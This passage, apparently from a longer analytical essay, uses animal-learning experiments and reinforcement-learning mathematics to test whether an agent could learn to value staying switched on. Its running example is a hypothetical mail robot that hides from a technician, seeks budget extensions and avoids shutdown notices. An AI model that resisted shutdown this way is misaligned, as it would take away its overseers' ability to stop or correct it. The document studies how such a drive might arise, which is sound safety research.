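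An agent has to be running to earn any reward in any situation, so "still running" fits both Skinner's idea and Rigoli's. This makes a persistent value for running more likely, but it also makes the persistence harder to interpret. Suppose letters, parcels and plants each account for a third of the mail robot's rewards. If the office stops using paper mail, the robot can still earn two thirds of the old total by running. It therefore still has a reason to avoid the technician, and we can't tell from its avoidance whether running has become an end. To find out, someone would have to make everything the robot does worthless. The token experiments did not go that far, because the animals could always exchange white tokens for food or water. They show that animals will work for a flexible means, but they don't show that the means becomes an end.

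### Signals that harm will not come

An agent might avoid shutdown, so research on escaping harm is also relevant. A *safety signal* predicts that something unpleasant will not happen. In a typical experiment, one sound comes before an electric shock and another signals that no shock is coming. Animals prefer options that produce the second sound, according to research that Rigoli reviews. But it isn't yet known whether they value the sound itself or only the freedom from shock it predicts.

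Avoidance can persist without further punishment. Gross (2006), in *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward*, gives the example of a monkey that learns to press a button to avoid a bitter drink and may keep pressing even if it never tastes the drink again. If behaviour needs regular reinforcement, this is puzzling unless avoiding the drink is itself rewarding each time. A monkey that always presses also never finds out whether the drink would still come if it stopped.

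The technician's departure could work as a safety signal for the mail robot. Suppose the robot has three letters left, and in the past the technician has switched it off on half of all visits and gone away without doing so on the other half, with no delivery in either case. The robot's situation has a value of 2.71 when the technician is gone and 0.9 × ½ × 2.71, or 1.22, while the technician is still there. If the technician leaves, the error is 0.9 × 2.71 − 1.22, which is also 1.22. This positive error strengthens whatever the robot has just done, perhaps rolling behind a desk.

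The robot has still not learned to value staying switched on for its own sake. A shock is unpleasant in itself, but being switched off brings the robot no negative reward and only prevents it from delivering more letters. If it learns separate values for a full bag and an empty one, the technician's departure won't reinforce anything when the bag is empty. A cruder learner that assigns one value to both could keep hiding with no letters left. Like the monkey, it would then miss the experience that might correct it, because if it always hid, it would never learn what happens when it stays.

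### New ends or signposts

Rigoli argues that these experiments show animals acquiring new ends. A planner's *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is in itself, and any outcome with a nonzero number is an end. If the light in Parkinson's experiment had a zero and mattered only because it led to sugar, the rats should have ignored it once they no longer wanted sugar. They still worked for it, so Rigoli concludes that its number was not zero. In this account, pairing the light with sugar first gives the light a cached value, which later enters the reward function the animal uses to make decisions.

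Rigoli suggests that evolution might favour treating something that usually leads to food as a goal, because this takes less effort than planning. Daw and colleagues expected brains to keep cached values for the same reason. People might acquire abstract ends this way too. Someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might come to value respecting tradition in general. Rigoli calls this idea speculative, but it is relevant to AI agents because "still running" is also more abstract than a light or a tone.

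The weak point is the step from cached value to reward function. Rigoli considers the objection that a cached value cannot, by definition, be part of a reward function, and replies that anyone who accepts that ends can be learned must allow that it can be. This reply shows that the step is possible, but Parkinson's experiment with rats doesn't show that it happened. An actor-critic learner would also press for the light, just as the robot came to prefer the mailroom door, without acquiring a new end. Its reward function would not change, and the light's value would still be an out-of-date estimate of future rewards.

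Other psychologists doubt that conditioned reinforcers have much value of their own. On the *signpost* view, a stimulus paired with food guides an animal by indicating where or when food is likely. In a 2010 experiment, Michael Davison and William Baum had four pigeons choose between two keys that sometimes produced food and sometimes only a green light. In some conditions, the key that produced more lights was also the better one for food, while in others it was the worse one. If the light were a reward, it should have drawn the pigeons towards whichever key had just produced it. Instead, which key they favoured next depended entirely on where the light indicated food was likely, whether or not the light had ever appeared together with food.

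Timothy Shahan reviewed a wider range of evidence the same year and found the signpost view a plausible alternative. Food makes behaviour harder to disrupt, but changing the supply of conditioned reinforcers seemed to have no such effect. An animal might also want a signal for the information it carries. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (2022) identifies a problem with the idea that animals work to see signals only because signals of good outcomes have become reinforcers. By the same reasoning, signals of bad outcomes should deter them, and an animal that works to see a signal can get either kind.

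The signpost view easily explains why Wolfe's chimpanzees chose the chips they needed, why Davison and Baum's pigeons followed what the light signalled, and why rats with no appetite for a food ignored a signal that only brought its flavour to mind. It is harder to reconcile with Parkinson's rats, which worked for a signpost to something they didn't want. Sharpe and colleagues' rats present the opposite problem, because they would not work for a sound they knew led to food. Yet they did work for a sound that had been followed only by another sound.

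Rigoli's view explains the value that survives in Parkinson's experiment with rats, and could explain Sharpe's second-order sounds. But stored values explain those results just as well, and also predict that the order of training matters. Neither account explains the behaviour that depends on a particular food. The results best fit an animal that uses both methods Daw and colleagues described, planning with the help of signposts and storing values that can go out of date.

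Animals gradually stop working for a signal, such as a light, if it keeps appearing without food. This process, called *extinction*, also favours the view that the signal carries stored value rather than having become an end in itself. Sugar remains attractive to a hungry rat even if it leads to nothing else, but the light loses its appeal unless food keeps following it. The light's value therefore behaves more like a prediction that experience can correct.

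Extinction does not necessarily erase what the animal learned. Fernando and colleagues describe it as a new memory that the signal is no longer followed by reward, which suppresses the old memory in the place where extinction happened. Reactions to an extinguished signal can return in a different cage or after time has passed. Researchers have not yet established whether a signal's power to reinforce new behaviour returns in the same way. The mail robot has only one number for each state, so unrewarded runs overwrite the old value and no copy remains that could return. An agent that stored different values for different settings could lose a value in one office and keep it in another.

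Extinction also requires the signal to keep appearing without the reward. An experimenter can easily show a rat a light a hundred times without giving it food. When the signal is "still running", the equivalent would be to keep an agent running and learning for long stretches in which nothing it did earned any reward. Ordinary training rarely does this, because its purpose is to provide rewards to learn from.

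## Outcome devaluation and what it can show

Extinction takes repeated experience without the reward. *Outcome devaluation* tests whether behaviour can change sooner. After training, experimenters make the outcome unwanted and then see whether the animal does less of the action that earned it. An animal that works out the consequences of its actions should cut back at once, while one that relies on cached values or habit should carry on until experience corrects it.

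Psychologists devised outcome devaluation to study actions. They wanted to find out whether a rat that presses a lever for food does so because it wants the food. Parkinson's and Rescorla's experiments applied the method to signals. The method bears directly on the fourth premise, that stored value outlasts the worth of the rewards. But a cached value is only one of several reasons why behaviour can persist after devaluation.

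### How the test works

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the first successful test in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the procedure. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave one group pellets together with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. A second group received the pellets and was made ill at separate times. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

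As with the light in Parkinson's experiment, illness never followed a lever press, so a value stored for pressing would not have changed. A rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

The final test leaves out the pellets for a similar reason. If pressing still produced them, a rat would find them unpleasant, and even a purely model-free learner would soon press less. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, explains that a test without reward measures what the animal learned earlier rather than what it is learning during the test. Leaving out the food eventually lowers pressing in every group, so researchers compare rats that dislike the pellets with rats that don't.

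If both groups press equally, the experimenter has to confirm that the rats did come to dislike the pellets. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports an experiment that did so. Lithium made the rats ill and clearly put them off their sugar pellets, yet in the test without pellets they pressed as much as rats given harmless salt injections. When the pellets came back, the rats that had been ill pressed less. They therefore already disliked the pellets during the first test, but this had no detectable effect on their pressing until the pellets returned.

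Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill, but this makes the animal less hungry in general. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, argue that changes in hunger act directly on habits, so a full rat might press less even if its pressing did not depend on any idea of food. One solution is to train two actions that earn different foods, then let the animal fill up on only one of the foods. If only the action that earned that food declines, a general loss of appetite can't be the reason.

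### Practice and habit

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After the rats came to dislike the pellets, only those with less practice pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual interpretation, that long practice turns a purposeful action into a *habit*, so the sight of the lever sets off the pressing whatever the pellets are worth to the rat.

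The amount of practice isn't the whole explanation. Nelson describes a 1980 experiment by Adams in which rats trained for only five days. In one session every press earned a pellet, and in four half-hour sessions a pellet became available about once a minute. Their pressing did not fall after devaluation either, and a later test with pellets confirmed that the rats disliked them.

In 1985 Dickinson argued that habits form when an animal no longer experiences how changes in its behaviour affect how much reward it gets. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat gets roughly as many by pressing ten times a minute as by pressing twenty. Once it settles into a steady rate, it no longer learns what other rates would bring. Nelson found that habits developed as rats reached stable rates of pressing. Even after long training, rats were sensitive to devaluation if their rewards had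 changed in size or had begun arriving on a different schedule. A mail robot that dodges the technician on every visit is much like a rat that presses steadily, because it never learns how much its deliveries depend on dodging.

### Rats that had not tasted the change

A planner can also fail the test if it has not learned that the outcome has lost its value. The psychologist Bernard Balleine showed this in 1992 with rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) describe the result in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*. Balleine let the rats eat until they were full and then gave them the lever. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full. The others kept pressing even though they did not need food.

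The same thing happens in the other direction. Lopez and Paredes-Olay trained 28 rats, in four groups of seven, to press a lever for a sweet drink while they had plenty of water. In the last training session, the groups averaged between 4.2 and 6.2 presses a minute. The researchers then made half of the rats thirsty and tested all of them without the drink. Thirst increased pressing only in the group that had previously tried the drink while thirsty. When the lever produced the drink again, both thirsty groups pressed at high rates, with no detectable difference between them. The rats that had not pressed more in the earlier test were evidently thirsty enough, but they had not known how good the drink would be when they were thirsty.

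Dickinson and Balleine called this *incentive learning*. In planning terms, the rat knows that pressing leads to pellets and separately stores a value for the pellets. Being full does not change that value until the rat eats a pellet in that state. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore still be pursuing a goal, but with an outdated estimate of what the pellets are worth.

Psychologists disagreed about how general the effect was. Balleine and Dickinson found that a single pairing of sugar with illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted the sugar again. Rescorla found a reduction without any further tasting. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. They tested 16 thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order to get sugar water. Half of the rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the rest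 had to do the reverse.

Eight of the rats received lithium, which made them ill, straight after a session with the sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. Both groups had behaved alike during that session, averaging 5.8 and 5.5 first actions a minute, and 6.9 and 6.5 second actions. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats given lithium straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a follow-up experiment, another taste of the sugar reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

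The same devaluation thus affected one action in the sequence but not the other. The mail robot's stored values show a similar pattern, falling at the door before they fall in the mailroom. But the robot had to make more trips before the mailroom's value fell, whereas the rats only had to taste the sugar. A plan that used an outdated value for sugar explains this better than a cached value for the first action does.

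### The search for habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that practice also creates habits in people. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn two snacks, each with its own abstract pattern on the screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

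De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that extra practice produces habits in people, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. One group of 36 had two practice trials with each signal, and the other 38 students had 33 trials with each. The researchers then disconnected the equipment for one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks. Students with a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but more practice did not make this more likely. The other four experiments were one with a loud noise instead of shocks, a game that rewarded people for responding to some signals and not others, and two repeats of Tricomi's snack experiment.

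Given the size of Tricomi's effect, eight people per group should have been enough to detect it. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24, though they acknowledge that their first three experiments differed a good deal from Tricomi's. Eva Pool and colleagues then repeated the snack experiment at several laboratories and also found that the one-day and three-day groups cut back by similar amounts.

Pool and colleagues found that most individuals in both groups had barely changed their behaviour. They suggested that one day of practice was already enough to form a habit, rather than concluding that the task produced no habits. Another team repeated the experiment in a brain scanner and reached the same conclusion.

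In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues proposed that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it during the test and could take it home. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, or thought that a high score was the point of the experiment, and none of these reasons would make their behaviour a habit.

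To make the loss of value harder to miss, the team replaced the snacks with money. Students pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added to a payment of up to €15. After training, they read that there was a crisis and that one of the two would now reduce their money. The analysis covered 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now lost them money, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.166).

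The researchers also sorted the students by how much their behaviour had changed. The more flexible group contained 31 of the 55 students with one day of practice and 40 of the 52 with three, 71 in total. Students who practised more were therefore more likely to be flexible, perhaps because they understood the task better. Most of the other 36 also cut back, but by less. They tended to rate the costly reward as less unpleasant than the flexible students did.

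These ratings correlated modestly with behaviour, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.20 when Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed Pool's data and 0.28 in the data from the brain-scanner study. Failed devaluation therefore explains some of the apparent habits, but other causes may also contribute.

One of those causes was the scoring, which counted some students as inflexible even though they never pressed for the costly reward during the test. They had pressed so little in training that their score could hardly drop. The experiment also had no comparison group that earned snacks, so the extra flexibility could have come from a more complete devaluation, from using money, or from being told about the change verbally.

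None of this shows that people lack habits, because the students had enough time for a planner to override one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Hardwick's team in which people learned responses to four images and then had to change two of those responses. Those who had practised for four days made more mistakes out of habit than those who had practised once, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Passing a devaluation test therefore shows that an agent's goal governed its behaviour on that occasion, but the agent may still have a habit or a cached value that would take over under pressure.

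### Three explanations for behaviour that persists

Suppose the mail robot has received the memo and still sets off down the corridor. It may have a high cached value for the corridor, which the memo did not change. It may have a habit of turning into the corridor. Or its goal may still be to make deliveries.

A cached value and a habit are easy to confuse, because many researchers treat model-free learning as a theory of habit. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed instead that habits store no value. An action becomes habitual in a situation just because the agent has often taken it there. In a simple version of this idea, each action *a* in a state *s* has a strength H(*s*, *a*) between 0 and 1, and taking the action raises it:

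$$H(s,a) := H(s,a) + \alpha\,[1 - H(s,a)]$$

The strengths of the actions not taken shrink towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength of turning into the corridor rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten turns and to 0.99 after fifty. The rule does not include reward, so trips that earn nothing would still strengthen the robot's habit, although they would lower a cached value.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues tested whether repetition has this effect on people (*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, 2024). In one task, they varied how often participants chose an option independently of the size of its reward. In another, they told participants what to choose and gave no rewards. The more often people had chosen an option in training, the stronger their habit was in the later test. This kind of habit had little connection with measures based on value. Earlier studies had also found only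 weak, statistically non-significant links between people's reliance on model-free learning and their persistence after devaluation. Persistence after devaluation is therefore poor evidence of a cached value, at least in people.

An agent may still be working for an outcome it wants even when the devaluation has succeeded. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention an experiment in which smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted still worked for cigarettes, because they knew they would want them later. A mail robot might likewise expect the office to bring back paper mail. It might also have come to want something that deliveries used to require, such as staying switched on.

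This last possibility makes it hard to use the test to assess the argument from stored value. Psychologists designed outcome devaluation to detect behaviour that no longer serves a goal, but behaviour that serves a new goal gives the same result. If the light in Parkinson's experiment had become an end for the rats, as Rigoli argues, making the sugar unpleasant would not have devalued what they were working for, and they would have kept pressing purposefully for the light.

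Further tests can separate the three explanations. The table gives the predictions for an agent whose behaviour has only one of these causes.

| Further test | Cached value | Habit without value | Outcome still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the outcome for free | Refuses it | Refuses it | Takes it |
| Offer a new action that leads to the same place | Learns the new action, at least for a time | Has no tendency to take it | Takes it once it knows where it leads |
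| Keep delivering the devalued outcome after the action | Behaviour declines | Behaviour does not weaken | Behaviour continues |
| Compare two actions with equal past rewards but unequal practice | No lasting preference | Prefers the more practised one | No preference if both lead to the same outcome |

Parkinson's experiment tested a new action, pressing a lever that the rats had never pressed before the sugar became unpleasant. Habit therefore can't explain why they learned to press it. They may have learned because the light had a cached value or because they still wanted the light.

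Real behaviour can have several of these causes at once. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, also discuss Andreas Eder and David Dignath's proposal that people follow a habit when overriding it would not be worth the effort. Someone who kept pressing a key for an unwanted snack might stop if each press cost them ten euros. An experimenter who tested only the snack would conclude that the behaviour was insensitive to its outcome, when the person kept pressing because the snack mattered too little to justify the effort of stopping.

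### Changed rewards and changed routes

Passing the test has more than one explanation too. A planner passes it, but so does an agent with a *successor representation*, which stores expected visits and rewards separately. Its number for a state *x*, starting from *s*, is

$$M(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[s_t=x]\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 whenever the agent is in state *x* and 0 otherwise. The value of *s* is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward in its state:

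$$V(s)=\sum_x M(s,x)\,R(x)$$

Carvalho and colleagues show that an agent can learn the numbers by temporal-difference learning, with visits taking the place of rewards. After moving from *s* to *s′*, it makes the update

$$M(s,x) := M(s,x)+\alpha\big[\mathbb{1}[s=x]+\gamma M(s',x)-M(s,x)\big].$$

An outcome devaluation test changes only a reward, so this agent passes as easily as a planner, without searching through possible futures.

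Ida Momennejad and colleagues published an experiment in 2017 that can tell the two apart. People learned that two entrances each led through a middle room to an end room, with a large reward on the left and a small one on the right. They then started from the middle rooms and, in one condition, found that the two rewards had swapped places. In another, the rewards had stayed where they were but the routes had swapped, so that the left middle room now led to the right end room. In both conditions, the right entrance had become the better choice, but nobody had used the entrances since the change.

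With rewards of 10 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the left entrance starts with a value of 8.1 and the right with 0.81. A model-free learner would keep choosing the left entrance after either change, because it has updated only the middle rooms' values. A planner would switch to the right entrance after both. An agent with a successor representation would switch if the rewards had changed, because it would multiply its stored 0.81 for the left end room by the new reward of 1. If the routes had changed, it would wrongly choose the left entrance, because it would still multiply that stored 0.81 by 10.

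People adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, as the successor representation predicts. They still adapted somewhat to changed routes, so Momennejad and colleagues suggested that people combine stored predictions with some planning.

Running can lose its purpose in either of these ways. If the office stops valuing letters, the reward has changed, and a mail robot with a successor representation would stop valuing running as soon as it learned of the change. If a second robot takes over the round, letters are worth as much as before, but running no longer leads to delivering them. The first robot would then overvalue running until it had experienced the new arrangement, a weakness that devaluing the letters would not reveal.

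Psychologists have a second test that changes the link between an action and its outcome. Nelson describes a version in which food comes when the rat refrains from pressing, and pressing delays or prevents it. A rat that keeps pressing has failed to adjust to what its action now does. However, the rat learns the new arrangement by experiencing it, so even a model-free learner would eventually adjust. The experiment with two entrances avoids this problem by teaching people about the change without letting them practise the choice.

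### Signals that change their appeal at once

In a *Pavlovian response*, an animal reacts to a signal, but the reaction doesn't affect whether the reward comes. For example, a rat approaches the food tray when it hears a tone. Many of these responses change as soon as the reward's worth changes, sooner than lever pressing does. This is surprising because researchers often model them with temporal-difference learning, so one might expect them to show the clearest signs of caching.

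Burton and Balleine point out that a rat that has become thirsty or full must try the food or drink before its lever pressing changes, but its Pavlovian responses change immediately. Balleine and colleagues saw a similar contrast after illness. Rats that kept pressing the lever for sugar were already less inclined to push open the panel in front of the food tray, whether or not they had tasted the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues think a Pavlovian process produces actions so close to the food.

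A defender of caching could reply that the brain multiplies a stored value by the animal's current hunger. A signal with a stored value of 8 would then have no appeal to a completely full animal, even though its stored value hadn't changed. But multiplying by hunger can't make an animal want something it has only ever disliked.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found such a reversal in 2013. They taught rats that the appearance of a lever predicted an unpleasantly salty squirt in the mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had tasted the salt again. The lever's cached value should still have been negative, so the rats must have stored something about what the lever predicted that allowed their new need for salt to change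 its appeal.

Other Pavlovian responses do resist devaluation. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015), a study of 48 rats, a signal predicted sugar, and illness later put some of the rats off the sugar. Those rats directed fewer responses at the place where it arrived but kept directing them at the signal. Responses to Rescorla's second-order tone also persisted.

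The fourth premise therefore does not hold for every signal that has come before a reward. Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their reaction to the lever because they had kept track of what it led to. An agent that kept track of what running leads to could lose interest in running just as quickly once those rewards had lost their worth. The stored value of running would outlast the rewards only if the agent had not kept track of what running leads to, or did not use that information when choosing.

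## Whether "still running" can carry a stored value

The third premise, that an agent can pick out "still running" and learn about it separately, has a serious problem. Animals and learning programs learn what a signal is worth by comparing what happens with it and without it, and an agent has no experience of what happens when it isn't running. The mail robot was running every time it delivered a letter, which makes running look like an ideal candidate for a stored value, but it was also running every time it missed a delivery or waited in an empty corridor.

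### Why a constant signal usually gains little

An animal does not always learn about a signal that has been paired with an outcome. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) played two-minute tones to 24 rats. Eight of them also received brief electric shocks at random times, whether or not the tone was playing. Another eight had the same schedule without the shocks that fell outside the tones, so both groups received about the same number of shocks during the tone. The last eight received fewer shocks, again at random times. Rescorla later played the tone while the rats pressed a lever for food. Only the rats that had never been shocked outside the tone pressed much less when they heard it.

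A second experiment, with 80 rats, varied the odds. Rats with a 40 per cent chance of a shock in any two minutes, tone or no tone, showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 10 per cent chance during the tone and none outside it were more afraid, although they had received far fewer shocks. Psychologists call the difference that a signal makes its *contingency*, and often measure it as

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{signal}) - P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no signal}).$$

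Someone watching the mail robot could calculate this for running. The chance of a reward while the robot is off is 0, so every reward depends on running. The robot can't make this calculation itself, because it observes nothing while it is off and so has no data for the second term.

Running also has to compete with signals that already predict the reward, as the uninformative sound did in Burke and colleagues' blocking experiment. Rescorla, in *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), explains blocking and contingency in the same way: animals change what they have learned only when something surprises them. A rule that Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 makes this exact. Each signal *i* has a strength $w_i$, and after each event every signal that was present changes by the same error:

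$$w_i := w_i + \alpha\Big(r - \sum_j w_j\Big)$$

The sum covers all the signals present, so what an animal learns about one signal depends on how well the others already predict the outcome. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* describes this dependence as a central assumption of the model.

Suppose the robot alternates between a door, where it earns 10, and a corridor, where it earns nothing, with a learning rate of 0.2. The first reward gives both running and the door a strength of 2. But the robot is also running in the corridor, so running loses some of its strength there each time the reward it predicts doesn't come. Its strength peaks at about 3.2 after the fourth reward and then falls towards 0, while the door's rises towards 10. The result resembles blocking, though it isn't blocking in the strict sense because the robot couldn't have learned about the door before it was running.

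A constant background can keep some value if nothing else predicts the reward. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with a smell that was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. For 11 of the mice, they then added water that arrived without any smell. These mice licked less in response to the smell, although water still followed it just as often, and licked more between trials. The researchers attribute this to a smaller temporal-difference error at the smell, because the unannounced water had raised the value of the moment before it and so the smell brought less of an improvement.

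The mice could learn what the apparatus was worth because they spent much of their time outside it. Time inside without reward matters too. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* describes an experiment in which rats could not learn to press a lever for food that arrived 64 seconds later. Rats that had first spent time in the chamber with no lever and no food did learn, perhaps because they no longer associated the food with the chamber instead of the lever. An AI agent has no experience of not running to compare with running, and it has little idle time in training.

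Even a high background value may do little to drive behaviour. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed Qian's data and data from several similar experiments. They concluded that how much a mouse licks depends partly on the jump in value when a signal appears, not only on the value itself. "Still running" is true the whole time an agent is acting, so it never appears as a signal and never produces a jump.

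### A large value that changes no choice

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts only the reward that arrives with the signals. A temporal-difference learner also counts later rewards, so the corridor has a value too, and an agent that keeps earning reward can store a large value that is common to every state. This common part has no effect on most decisions. Suppose a constant *c* is added to the value of every state, and the agent compares two actions that lead to states $s_1$ and $s_2$:

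$$r_1+\gamma\,[V(s_1)+c] \quad\text{against}\quad r_2+\gamma\,[V(s_2)+c]$$

Both sides have gained γ*c*, so the better action is still the better one.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, show how large the constant can be in tasks that never end. If an agent following a fixed policy earns an average reward of $\bar r$ per step, the value of each state is

$$V(s)=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}+\tilde V(s)+e(s),$$

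where $\tilde V(s)$ measures how much better or worse than average the state is, and $e(s)$ is an error that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. In their example, an agent goes round a loop of three states and earns 3 on one of the three steps, an average of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the states have values of 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96, and the constant accounts for 10 of each. With a discount factor of 0.99, it accounts for 100, and the states still differ by only about 2.

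If any part of a stored value can be called the value of running, it is this constant, which is what an average future is worth to an agent that keeps running. Naik and colleagues removed it by subtracting the average reward from every reward. They tested the method on an agent that accepted or rejected jobs arriving at a set of servers. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent's typical stored values fell from about 1,434 to 0.5, and it performed at least as well as before. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that a version of the method also removes much, but not all, of the constant when neural networks estimate the values.

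The agent also does not necessarily store the constant in one place. In a table of values, it is spread over every entry. Many neural networks have a *bias weight*, which is attached to an input that is always 1. Naik and colleagues point out that the learned value of this weight depends on all the other inputs and does not generally equal the constant, even though the weight seems a natural place to store the value of running.

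### When one option ends the run

The constant no longer cancels when one of the options is to stop. The end state always has a value of 0, so *c* adds γ*c* to the value of an action that lets the agent continue and nothing to the value of one that leads to the end state. For this reason, Naik and colleagues warn against using their method in tasks that end. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

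Suppose an agent can work or stop at each step. Working earns 1 and continues the run, while stopping earns 3 and ends it. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 10, so the agent works. If an engineer subtracted the average reward of 1 from both rewards, working would be worth 0 and stopping 2, and the agent would stop immediately. The agent therefore carries on only because of this constant, which made no difference to the choice of route.

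Now the office cuts the reward for working to 0. A planner that knows about the cut compares 3 for stopping at once with 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, for working one more step and then stopping. It stops at once. A caching agent still has a stored value of 10 for working, and corrects it only by working. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded step changes the stored value Q to

$$Q + 0.1\,(0+0.9\,Q-Q)=0.99\,Q,$$

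a loss of 1 per cent.

| Unrewarded steps so far | Stored value of working | Value of stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 3 | Work |
| 30 | 7.40 | 3 | Work |
| 60 | 5.47 | 3 | Work |
| 90 | 4.05 | 3 | Work |
| 119 | 3.02 | 3 | Work |
| 120 | 2.99 | 3 | Stop |

The agent stops after 120 steps of unrewarded work. Discounting over that delay reduces the reward of 3 to about 0.00001, valued at the moment of the cut, so the agent has lost almost everything it could still have earned.

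The delay is long because the agent judges working mainly by what it expects from working later, and that expectation is also out of date. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the delay to 24 steps. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would take about 3,500 steps to stop, because the value it gives to working would start at 100 and fall by only 0.1 per cent a step. Having other ways to keep running would also lengthen the delay. If the agent could idle for no reward, and had learned before the cut that idling was worth 9, both values would have to fall before it stopped, which would take 230 steps.

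The caching agent resists stopping for a while but doesn't value running for its own sake, though someone who watched only the first hundred steps might conclude that it did. As with the mailroom, its stored value is only a forecast. The agent stops on its own once the forecast falls below 3, provided it keeps learning and running itself brings no reward.

The learner also has to register that a run has ended. A robot that has been switched off can't update anything, so the training program makes the last correction and passes the new values on to the next run. This correction depends on why the run ended. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes *termination*, where the task itself is over, from *truncation*, where a time limit cut the run short. The learner counts future reward as 0 after termination,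 but after truncation it uses its estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to receive.

If a race terminates after the last lap, a driving agent may cross the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later, because nothing after the line counts. If the race is only truncated there, the agent has reason to drive as though the race would continue. Training that ends every run by truncation therefore gives an agent no evidence that it loses anything when a run ends. The learner treats the last step like any other, and "still running" is a signal that never changes.

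### Cues that do vary

An agent never observes itself switched off, but it can observe signs of how long it has left. A program may have a budget of steps, computing time or money that runs down as it works. A robot has a battery gauge, and a game character may have a health reading. The agent may also receive a shutdown notice or see a technician at the door.

Each of these can pass Rescorla's test, because reward differs depending on whether the cue is there or how high the reading is. If the working agent gets a reward of 1 on each step and its run ends when a budget runs out, the number of steps left determines how much reward it can still get.

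| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1.90 | 4.10 | 6.51 | 8.78 | 10 |

An agent that used one unrewarded step to raise its budget from five steps to ten would have a positive error of about 1.8, which would strengthen whatever it had done to get the extension. Similarly, if a low reading on a battery gauge means that each step has a one-in-five chance of being the last, the value of working falls from 10 to 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6.

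A shutdown notice lowers the reward the agent can expect. According to *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, a signal's importance to animals depends on how far it changes the rate of reward from the usual rate in that setting, and a signal can lower that rate as well as raise it, just as a safety signal lowers the rate of shocks.

None of these cues gains value automatically. If an agent always finishes its task with half the budget unspent, the reading doesn't help it predict reward. If every notice in training arrives after the last letter, the robot loses no reward and has no reason to avoid a notice. Animals also learn about some cues more readily than others. Rats more easily connect illness with a taste, and pain from outside the body with a light or sound. An agent might likewise learn faster from a battery level supplied as a number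 than from a sentence about maintenance in a long message.

### From separate cues to running itself

A robot that seeks out chargers, asks for bigger budgets and avoids technicians may have stored a separate value for each. The third premise requires something common to all three, such as an internal estimate of how long the run will last. A new kind of warning, such as the robot's first letter from a scrapyard, would show the difference. A robot with only separate values would have no learned reaction to the letter, while one that understood it and used it to lower a general estimate of its remaining time would react immediately.

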